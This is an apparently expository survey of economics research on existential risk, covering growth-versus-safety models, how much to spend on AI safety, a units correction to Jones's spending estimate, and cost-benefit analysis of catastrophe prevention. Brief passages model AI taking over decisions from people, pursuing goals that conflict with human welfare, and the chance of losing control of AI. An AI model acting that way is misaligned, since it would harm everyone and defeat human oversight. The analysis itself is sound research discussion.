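The rate ρ affects how high the hazard is and when safety spending begins, but not whether humanity can survive. If μ is above 1, even a very impatient planner ends up with a falling hazard, and it falls at the same long-run speed whatever ρ is. The hazard's level and the start of safety spending depend on ρ because the ceiling on V is 1/(ρ(μ − 1)), which is 100 in the simulation and would be 200 if ρ were 1% instead of 2%. Once people are rich enough for V to be near its ceiling, the more patient planner would consume 24% less at any given level of technology and face a hazard 43% lower. Growth can have the same effect on safety policy as patience, since halving ρ lowers the share of output that people consume by as much as 23 years of growth would.

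The two kinds of risk that matter for the paradox of doom also have different effects in the model. If unavoidable natural risk rose by one percentage point, taking ρ from 2% to 3% a year, the future would be worth a third less and the planner would accept about 38% more man-made risk. If technology turned out to be twice as dangerous (a doubling of k), the planner would cut consumption by 24%, and the hazard would rise by only 15%. Bad news about risks that people can control therefore makes this society more careful, even though it raises the discount rate.

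In the simulation, the effective discount rate changes little, rising from about 2.02% to just under 2.2% and then drifting back towards 2%. A planner who assumed that today's hazard would last forever would give nearly the right weight to welfare thirty years ahead, but the falling hazard matters much more for welfare a thousand years ahead.

### When faster growth makes survival more likely

If the danger comes from technologies that already exist, cumulative risk is the hazard added up over the years people spend at each level of technology. Faster growth shortens the time at each level. If technology suddenly advanced by ten years today, the annual hazard would rise from about 0.11% to 0.13%, but humanity would skip ten years of risk, and its chance of lasting survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

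Stopping growth would be much worse. If the hazard stayed at today's level, humanity would have about a one in three chance of lasting another thousand years and no chance of lasting for ever. Growth that keeps slowing down might not be enough either. With the simulation's constants, extinction would be certain even if technology grew as the fourth power of time.

The argument is weaker if the danger lies in developing a technology, as with an experiment that can go wrong only once. Ten experiments that each carry a 0.1% risk carry the same total risk whether scientists do them in one year or in ten. If crowding them together makes each one more dangerous, faster growth raises the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that safety spending can reverse this, because people take more care when more experiments are under way. They acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this effect by assuming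 that one safety measure covers every experiment under way. Testing wastewater for new viruses does that, but protective equipment does not, since each laboratory needs its own.

Stopping development permanently would be safest if development were the only source of danger. In the abstract of the newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They add, in a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), that the safest growth rate may be finite if faster experimentation raises the hazard more than proportionally, but stays above zero as long as existing technologies pose any risk.

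These results concern speeding up everything at once, but people can also speed up safety research and slow down the dangerous work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, building stronger models and safety research. Slower development prolongs the danger from models already running and leaves the danger of each advance unchanged, but it also gives safety research time to reduce every later hazard. In a scenario built on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, the chance of losing control of AI is 75% at full speed. If the laboratory does safety research first and then follows its original development path, the chance is 8%, even when safety research is assumed to be only slightly more productive than it must be to meet the scenario's targets. Gan stresses that nobody knows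 how productive safety research is.

### Who chooses the safety budget?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion about growth depends on their planner setting x correctly every year. In one of their examples, safety improves on a fixed schedule regardless of technology, and a large enough acceleration reduces a positive chance of survival to zero. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, but regard such a failure as the exception.

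Carl Shulman argued in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, that the failure may be common. Countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and they may keep spending however rich they become. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, make a similar point about companies. In their model, once the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Wealth does not make countries or companies in these situations safer, because each would bear the drawbacks of its own caution alone.

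Thorstad objected to the 2020 version for a different reason. According to *Summary*, he thought it wrongly made consumption the source of danger, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. But the planner still lowers the hazard by giving up consumption, and the formula assumes that giving up enough always works. That seems plausible for a risk like engineered pandemics, since people can pay for better ventilation and faster vaccines. It is less clear what a rich society could buy to make a hostile superintelligent AI safe.

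### A single gamble on faster growth

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), models a society that decides whether to use one dangerous technology. In his first model, each year that people run AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones asks how long they should run it.

Another year of risky growth is worthwhile as long as 10% more consumption is worth more than avoiding a 1% chance of death. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. People should therefore continue until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption. With log utility (μ = 1), that takes 40 years, by which time they consume 55 times as much and have faced a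 one in three risk of extinction. With μ = 2 it takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%, and with μ = 3 it takes about half as long, with a risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start, whatever the value of μ.

The discount rate makes no difference here. The gain in consumption and the loss of life would both last forever, so a higher rate shrinks both in the same proportion.

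The second model adds the growth that people would have had without AI, with consumption growing at 2% a year and 1% of people dying each year. With AI, consumption grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, but there is a one-time risk of extinction at the start. AI may also halve mortality. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| μ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
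|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The result depends heavily on μ. If we set today's utility at 6 a year and μ at 2, ten times today's consumption gives 6.9, and no amount of consumption gives more than 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that gain, so AI only brings it forward. With log utility (μ = 1), utility has no upper limit, and Jones shows that a planner would then accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing and prefers μ above 1.

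The same calculation implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. With μ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years. In the first model, the poorer person should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, while the richer person should accept less than 0.8%.

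### Longer lives at a zero discount rate

If AI raises only consumption, a more patient society accepts less risk. The largest acceptable risk falls to zero as the effective discount rate does, because an unlimited future is at stake and the gain in utility each year is limited.

When AI also lengthens lives, the result reverses. In Jones's example, a fixed number of people are born every year, each lives for 100 years, and nobody discounts the future. If AI doubles their lifespan, twice as many people are alive at any time, so every future year contains twice as much utility. A planner who adds up everyone's utility should then accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. Giving the future more weight increases both the loss from extinction, which would destroy all future utility, and the gain from longer lives, which would double it. The ceiling on utility from consumption also doesn't limit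 the value of extra years of life.

The effect is even larger in his main model. If AI halves mortality, and the discount rate is lowered so that the effective rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, the largest acceptable risk is about 91% when μ is 2 or 3.

The planner's gain comes entirely from a larger population, because Jones keeps births the same while deaths fall. If people who lived longer had fewer children, and the population grew at the same rate as before, halving mortality would add nothing to the planner's total. The largest acceptable risk at 10% growth and μ of 2 would go back to 4.9%. It would also be 4.9% for a planner who counted average utility, however many children people had. A selfish person would still welcome the gamble, since a 50% chance of living twice as long is as good as an ordinary life for certain if they discount the future only because they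 might die. So the result is strongest for selfish people and for planners who value a larger population.

Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to 10% of the population dying, and that many people would not. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden's 2024 post on *The AI Dilemma* added a choice to pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code for those results and said a corrected version does find that pausing is best in some cases.

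### AI takeover and the value of a year of life

*The Economics of p(doom)* asks a similar question about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec and Prettner divide the future into four uncertain steps: whether such AI arrives (p₁), whether it takes over decisions from people (p₂), whether its goals then conflict with human welfare (p₃), and, if they don't at first, whether it later goes wrong and cannot correct itself (p₄). The probability of doom is

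p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, this is 19%. If transformative AI never arrives, economic growth continues much as before. If it arrives and people stay in control, growth is somewhat faster. Growth becomes explosive only if AI takes over and remains aligned with human interests, an outcome called "cornucopia".

They describe several ways a takeover could end badly. The AI might not care about people. Its goals might leave out something people need, such as oxygen, or include something that kills them. The side effects of very fast growth might build up until they are lethal. Or the AI might stop working after people come to depend on it.

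In Growiec and Prettner's baseline case, AI takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, μ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. The planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.) The planner would build the AI even if extinction were certain to follow, as long as it came at least 196 years later. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world should spend far more on AI safety.

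Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% is much lower than Jones's figures, even though their growth rate is three times as high, mainly because they assume a year of life is worth far more. Jones set this value at six years of consumption to match American data. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against the level at which life is no better than death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With μ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. The table shows how the largest acceptable immediate risk changes if we use Jones's value of life and keep everything else in Growiec and Prettner's baseline.

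| μ | Value of a year of life implied by their results, in years of consumption | Largest acceptable risk, their results | Largest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Nobody behaves as though a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption. Anyone who did would spend nearly everything they had on avoiding small risks of death. The conclusion that AI must be almost perfectly safe therefore depends on an implausible value of life as well as on μ. Some experts put the chance of doom above even 8%, so a planner who believed them should still refuse the gamble.

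Growiec and Prettner say that a more patient society would accept a higher immediate risk. This holds with log utility, where cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the largest acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. But with μ at 1.5, the same cut lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%, because a patient planner can wait for ordinary growth to bring most of the same benefits. Background extinction risk works like a higher discount rate here too. A planner with a 0.2% rate who learned of an unavoidable hazard of 0.8% a year would accept an AI risk of 0.22% instead of 0.08%.

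They also consider an AI whose danger grows with the economy, so that the yearly hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points each time the logarithm of consumption rises by 1, humanity lasts 125 years on average at 10% growth and 72 years at 30%. Faster growth shortens humanity's future here because an AI with fixed goals never spends anything on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth lengthens it because people respond to danger by consuming less.

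## How much to spend on survival, with and without future generations

The growth models are about how much danger a society should accept in return for faster growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumed that people will build advanced AI anyway, that it might kill everyone, and that money can make this less likely. He then asked how much they should spend.

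### The spending rule

In his model, a person has an income of 1 over a period of about ten years and spends a share s of it on safety, which leaves 1 − s to consume. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability P, and P falls as s rises. People who survive get the continuation value V, which in the main version is only the utility of the rest of their own lives. They choose s to maximise

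u(1 − s) + [1 − P(s)] × V

Spending slightly more costs them some utility now and gains them the fall in P multiplied by V. On the best plan the two are equal:

u′(1 − s) = −P′(s) × V

Multiplying both sides by s and dividing by u′(1 − s) × (1 − s) gives the rule

s/(1 − s) = E × P × L

E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. P is the risk that remains to be reduced. L is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in units of their current consumption.

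As in Thorstad's model, a higher P, the danger that people are paying to reduce, raises spending, while a higher background risk lowers V, and so lowers L and spending. Jones would include the background risk in the discount factor and expects it to be too small to matter much.

Jones calculates L from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use. Dividing that by average consumption in the United States, about $56,000 a year, gives an L of about 180. For a quick estimate, he sets P at 1% and E at 0.01, which he considers a low value. The right-hand side is then 1.8%, so people should spend about that share of their income on safety.

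His fuller calculation assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. In ten million simulations that varied the initial risk between 0% and 2%, along with the other assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. None of these figures gives any weight to future generations.

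### A mistake in the units

These figures are too high. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 per person, and lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life saved ten years from now at $7.5 million, because someone who is 40 today will have fewer years left by then, so this reduction in risk is worth only about $25,000. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth $100,000 by Jones's estimate, or about 12% of GDP per head each year for a decade.

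The error comes from mixing two units of time. L is the value of a life in years of consumption, but s is a share of ten years' consumption. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 decades of consumption, so L should be ten times smaller. The quick estimate then falls from 1.8% to about 0.18%. In the fuller calculation, the best level of spending is zero because even the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety.

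Making L ten times smaller has the same effect on the best yearly spending as making the initial risk ten times smaller. Jones's 15.8% is therefore right for a 10% risk of extinction within ten years. The table gives the best yearly spending from his equation with and without the units corrected.

| Initial risk over ten years | Jones's equation | With units corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
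| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 1%, also counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With the correction, roughly 85% of his main simulations would recommend spending nothing. If the initial risk can be anywhere up to 10%, as in another set of runs, about half would. The conclusion that people should spend heavily for purely selfish reasons therefore holds only if the risk is well above 1%. Many experts give higher figures. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although it covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and was not limited to the next ten years.

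In the corrected figures, the two kinds of extinction risk also move spending in opposite directions. At an AI risk of 5%, people should spend 8.3% of GDP. If the AI risk doubles, they should spend 15.8%. If the AI risk stays at 5% but other dangers add a 10% chance that everyone dies in the same decade, they should spend about 7%.

The model's most doubtful assumption concerns what the first few billion dollars would achieve. Jones based his curve on the effect of spending a whole year's GDP. On that curve, $100 billion a year for ten years would cut a 1% risk by only about 0.012 percentage points. To be worth its total cost of about $2,900 per American, it would have to cut the risk by about 0.04 points. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. His curve does not support that claim, but he may well be right, because the world has so far spent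 so little on AI safety that the best projects probably remain unfunded.

### What economists said about it

Two economists have published comments on the paper, and neither discusses the units. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari asked whether human extinction is simply the sum of everyone's deaths, as the calculation assumes. He also pointed out that many proposals for making AI safer would change how fast companies develop it, so safety spending is hard to separate from the choice of how much AI to build. For comparison, he put American spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

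Lashkari also suggested that people who cannot put a probability on extinction might plan for the worst probability they consider plausible. This would raise spending if they were unsure only about the size of the risk. But they are also unsure whether safety spending works, and planning for the worst would mean assuming that it achieves nothing, which is a reason not to spend.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compared Jones's figures with what governments spend on a danger that might kill everyone. The United States spent less than $2 billion on defence against asteroids between 2015 and 2024, including a 2022 mission that successfully changed an asteroid's path. Chevalier estimates that without this programme, an asteroid would have had a 2.4 in a million chance each year of killing all or much of the American population, and guesses that the programme has halved this chance.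 Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives on average. At a generous total cost of $3 billion, each life saved cost about $750,000, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

A low cost per life does not prove that the government undervalues lives, because it may have stopped after buying the only cheap protection available. Chevalier's inference holds only if the next billion dollars would save as many lives as the last, and she accepts that it might save fewer. Still, the gap is wide, and she counted only ten years of benefits from a reduction she assumes is permanent.

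Asteroid defence is useful for judging the paradox of doom because impatience cannot explain why spending on it is low. A risk of a few in a million adds almost nothing to anyone's discount rate. The public isn't opposed either. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought that NASA should not monitor asteroids. Chevalier suggests that spending is low because people find tiny probabilities hard to judge and because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone else for free. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing.

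### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Jones's model starts with a curve for the effect of spending, while Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start with a list of projects. The list includes better protective equipment and vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new viruses, arms control and research on AI safety. They estimate that the whole list would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points in that decade.

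The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such an event. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets all the benefits after ten years, and they discount at 7% a year, the highest rate in official guidance. The benefit is still $646 billion.

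With less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect, and they use a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%.

Discounting for extinction would hardly affect this result. If other dangers carried a 1% yearly risk of extinction, ten times the Stern Review's figure, and the government added this to its 7% discount rate, the benefit would fall from $646 billion to about $588 billion. Ten years is too short for the added risk to reduce the benefit much, and the lives saved are valued using the value of a statistical life rather than centuries of future welfare.

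The result is far more sensitive to the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk. To defend that figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours that differ in everything we are unsure about, and claim that the projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The projects would fail Shulman and Thornley's test if they cut the risk by less than 0.06 points. On Jones's curve for AI, spending $400 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. The two calculations cover different dangers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap shows that the result depends heavily on how much the best projects can reduce risk.

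They have an argument for spending on pandemic prevention that does not depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic projects on their list would cost. If such pandemics happen about once a century, that reduction would mean preventing one in five.

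### What future generations add

Philosophers disagree about whether preventing extinction also benefits people who would not otherwise exist. On the total view, extra happy lives count as a gain. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. The version relevant here counts only people who will exist anyway.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is already close to this person-affecting view. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 belong to people alive in 2025. Those life-years alone are worth $517 billion, which is more than the cost. Most of the rest belong to children who will be born before 2035. These children will exist whether or not the government buys vaccines, so they count under this view too.

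The total view also counts everyone who would be born after 2035. To show how much this adds, the table gives the expected years of life at stake per person now alive. It assumes that the population is constant, that everyone alive has another 40 years to live, and that extinction is the only reason to discount.

| Yearly extinction risk after the danger passes | Only people alive now count | Everyone counts |
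|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 years | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 33 years | 100 years |

Counting future generations makes survival about 25 times as valuable at the lower risk, but only three times as valuable at the higher risk. Moving from the lower to the higher background risk reduces the value of survival by 90% on the total view, but by only about 16% for people alive now. The part of the paradox of doom that still holds, the effect of risks a policy cannot reduce, is therefore mainly a problem for people who care about the distant future. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because it would kill 8 billion people can believe the background risk is high and still want to spend almost as much on survival as if it were low.

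Jones includes future generations in a limited way, by adding one generation the size of the present population and valuing each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This is a modest addition compared with the total view, but with the units corrected, it raises the best spending against a 1% AI risk from nothing to 4.9% of GDP.

Shulman and Thornley warn against basing government policy on the total view. If losing all future generations is an overwhelming loss, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in extinction risk, which voters would never accept. Parfit's answer, to limit sacrifice directly, would avoid this, but a government would have to decide where to set the limit, whereas cost-benefit analysis already includes one.

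They also think that adopting the total view would reduce the risk only slightly further, because most of the best projects already pass the ordinary test. Later projects also reduce the risk by less. If an engineered virus has a 10% chance of escaping, and a 10% chance of destroying civilisation if it does, the overall risk is 1%. Halving either probability cuts the risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

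The main exception is a refuge in which a small group could survive and rebuild, because it would save very few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay, as agencies already do for some other moral commitments. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year.

### Are other benefits as lasting?

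Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because humanity could recover if 1% of people survived. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept the total view and ask whether humanity would recover. If the population stayed 99% smaller forever, the first war would destroy 99% of the future, and extinction would destroy only the remaining 1% in addition.

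To compare policies, they imagine governments that care only about people alive now and divide a fixed budget between different disasters. Such governments keep moving money until a dollar saves the same number of current lives wherever they spend it. A disaster that kills a tenth of the population costs a tenth as many current lives as extinction, so at that point the last dollar must reduce its probability by ten times as much. A philanthropist who cares about all generations now adds a dollar. The good it does is proportional to

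share of future lives lost in the disaster / share of current lives lost

Alexandrie and Eden call this the long-term value ratio. For extinction it is 1, because all current and future lives are lost. If the 10% disaster also leaves the population 10% smaller for ever, its ratio is 1 too, and preventing it is as good a use of the dollar as preventing extinction. Preventing extinction is the best use only if the population recovers from lesser disasters.

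Suppose a plague kills people but leaves land and machines intact. Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have, and the standard models differ on this.

| What determines family size | After the plague | Long-term value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Survivors have as many children as before, so the loss is permanent | 1 |
| Limited natural resources (Malthus) | Survivors have more land and food, so they have more children until the population recovers | Below 1 |
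| Parents' income and time (Barro and Becker) | Higher wages make children easier to afford, but also make time spent raising them more costly | Below or above 1 |

With standard values for the third model, a plague that kills less than about 13% of people reduces the population by a smaller percentage in the long run than at first, while a larger plague reduces it by more. The forum post *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* gives the highest ratio of long-run to initial loss as just under 2.4, for a plague that kills about 35%, which implies that the population would end up more than 80% smaller. Alexandrie and Eden say only that ratios above 1 are possible, and the calculation doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

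Their more general result is that the population does not recover from disasters that destroy people and capital in the same proportion. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. Wages and wealth per person do not change, so people have as many children as they would have without the war, and the population stays at half its previous size. The argument assumes that doubling workers and capital doubles output, and that capital can replace natural resources. If it cannot, survivors also have more land each, and Alexandrie notes in a summary that the result then holds only if the war destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

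The same reasoning applies to saving lives. A mosquito net programme saves a life for about $5,000. Giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. In the model, their descendants then make the population permanently larger. If the future will contain 10^24 lives, a figure Alexandrie and Eden take from Greaves and MacAskill, saving one life now adds about 125 trillion later lives. Per dollar, this is about a thousand times better than Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for preventing engineered pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden do not take the number literally, because it depends on the same model of family size holding for ever.

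The result is fragile. Suppose there is a 10% chance each century that something resets the population to a level that does not depend on its past size, such as a shortage of land or energy, or a new way of producing people. A saved life then affects population size for about a thousand years on average, and adds around 14 later lives instead of 125 trillion. A population that is 1% too small may return to the size it would have had, but an extinct one cannot. Unless the chance of a reset is extremely small, preventing extinction keeps a large advantage on the total view.

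Alexandrie and Eden answer that permanent gains are possible even when resources limit the population, for example by preventing the permanent loss of farmland. If people eventually settle other galaxies, they permanently lose access to about 1 part in 5 billion of the reachable universe for each year they delay. But on those figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 5 billion.

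The formula also assumes that governments already divide their budgets sensibly between disasters. Chevalier's figures for asteroids suggest that governments neglect extinction even when judged by the lives of their own citizens. If they neglect it more than other disasters, an extra dollar spent on preventing extinction does more good than the ratio implies. Donors also usually can't choose how severe a disaster to prevent. The forum post points out that money for pandemic preparedness makes mild, severe and fatal pandemics all less likely, so the differences between causes are probably smaller than the ratios suggest.

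Background extinction risk reduces the advantage of a permanent benefit over one that lasts only a few decades. It does not affect the comparison between two permanent benefits, because both last as long as humanity does.

### Impatience or free-riding?

If prevention passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, impatience alone cannot explain why governments fail to pay for it. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, offered other explanations in a lecture on the economics of extinction, the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). Unborn people cannot vote or pay us to protect them. Each country hopes that others will bear the cost. Companies profit from making technology more powerful but gain much less from making it safer. Nobody can measure the risks well, and a government that prevents a disaster has nothing to show voters.

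Only the first of these is close to impatience. A government that wanted to correct it could use a lower discount rate, as the British review recommended for projects whose benefits come in a crisis, or count what citizens would pay to protect later generations. It could also borrow, so that later taxpayers share the cost. Those taxpayers will exist to repay the debt only if humanity survives, in which case they will have benefited from the spending.

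A lower discount rate does not solve free-riding. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a project that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. At a discount rate of 7%, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not pay for it alone. At 3%, it is worth about $945 billion, which is still less than it costs. The European Union has about 450 million people, and Chevalier reports that European estimates of the value of a life are about half the American ones, so at 7% the project is worth another $440 billion to Europeans. The combined value of about $1.09 trillion exceeds the cost, so the two should pay for it together, without either becoming more patient.

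This suggests a different reason for the binding international agreements that Growiec and Prettner recommend as a remedy for impatience. Such agreements work because each country's contribution also secures the contributions of the others, without making any country more patient.

Agreements on AI have to do more than share costs. Chevalier warns that if rich countries slow their AI development, others may speed up, especially poorer countries that would gain more from faster growth. Companies are in a similar race. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones says each may keep going because it thinks it might be safer than its rivals. He suggests taxing the chips that companies use to train AI and spending the money on safety research. A tax makes companies pay for some of the risk they create, but if only one country has the tax, the work may move abroad. He also suggests controls like those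 on nuclear weapons, which would require countries to check on one another.

Neither patience nor cooperation will help if voters and politicians ignore the risk. Leigh points out that learning about extinction does an individual voter little good, because one vote changes almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about campaigning, since everyone benefits from the efforts of a few. They expect people who care about the distant future to do this work, because those people have a reason to do it unpaid.
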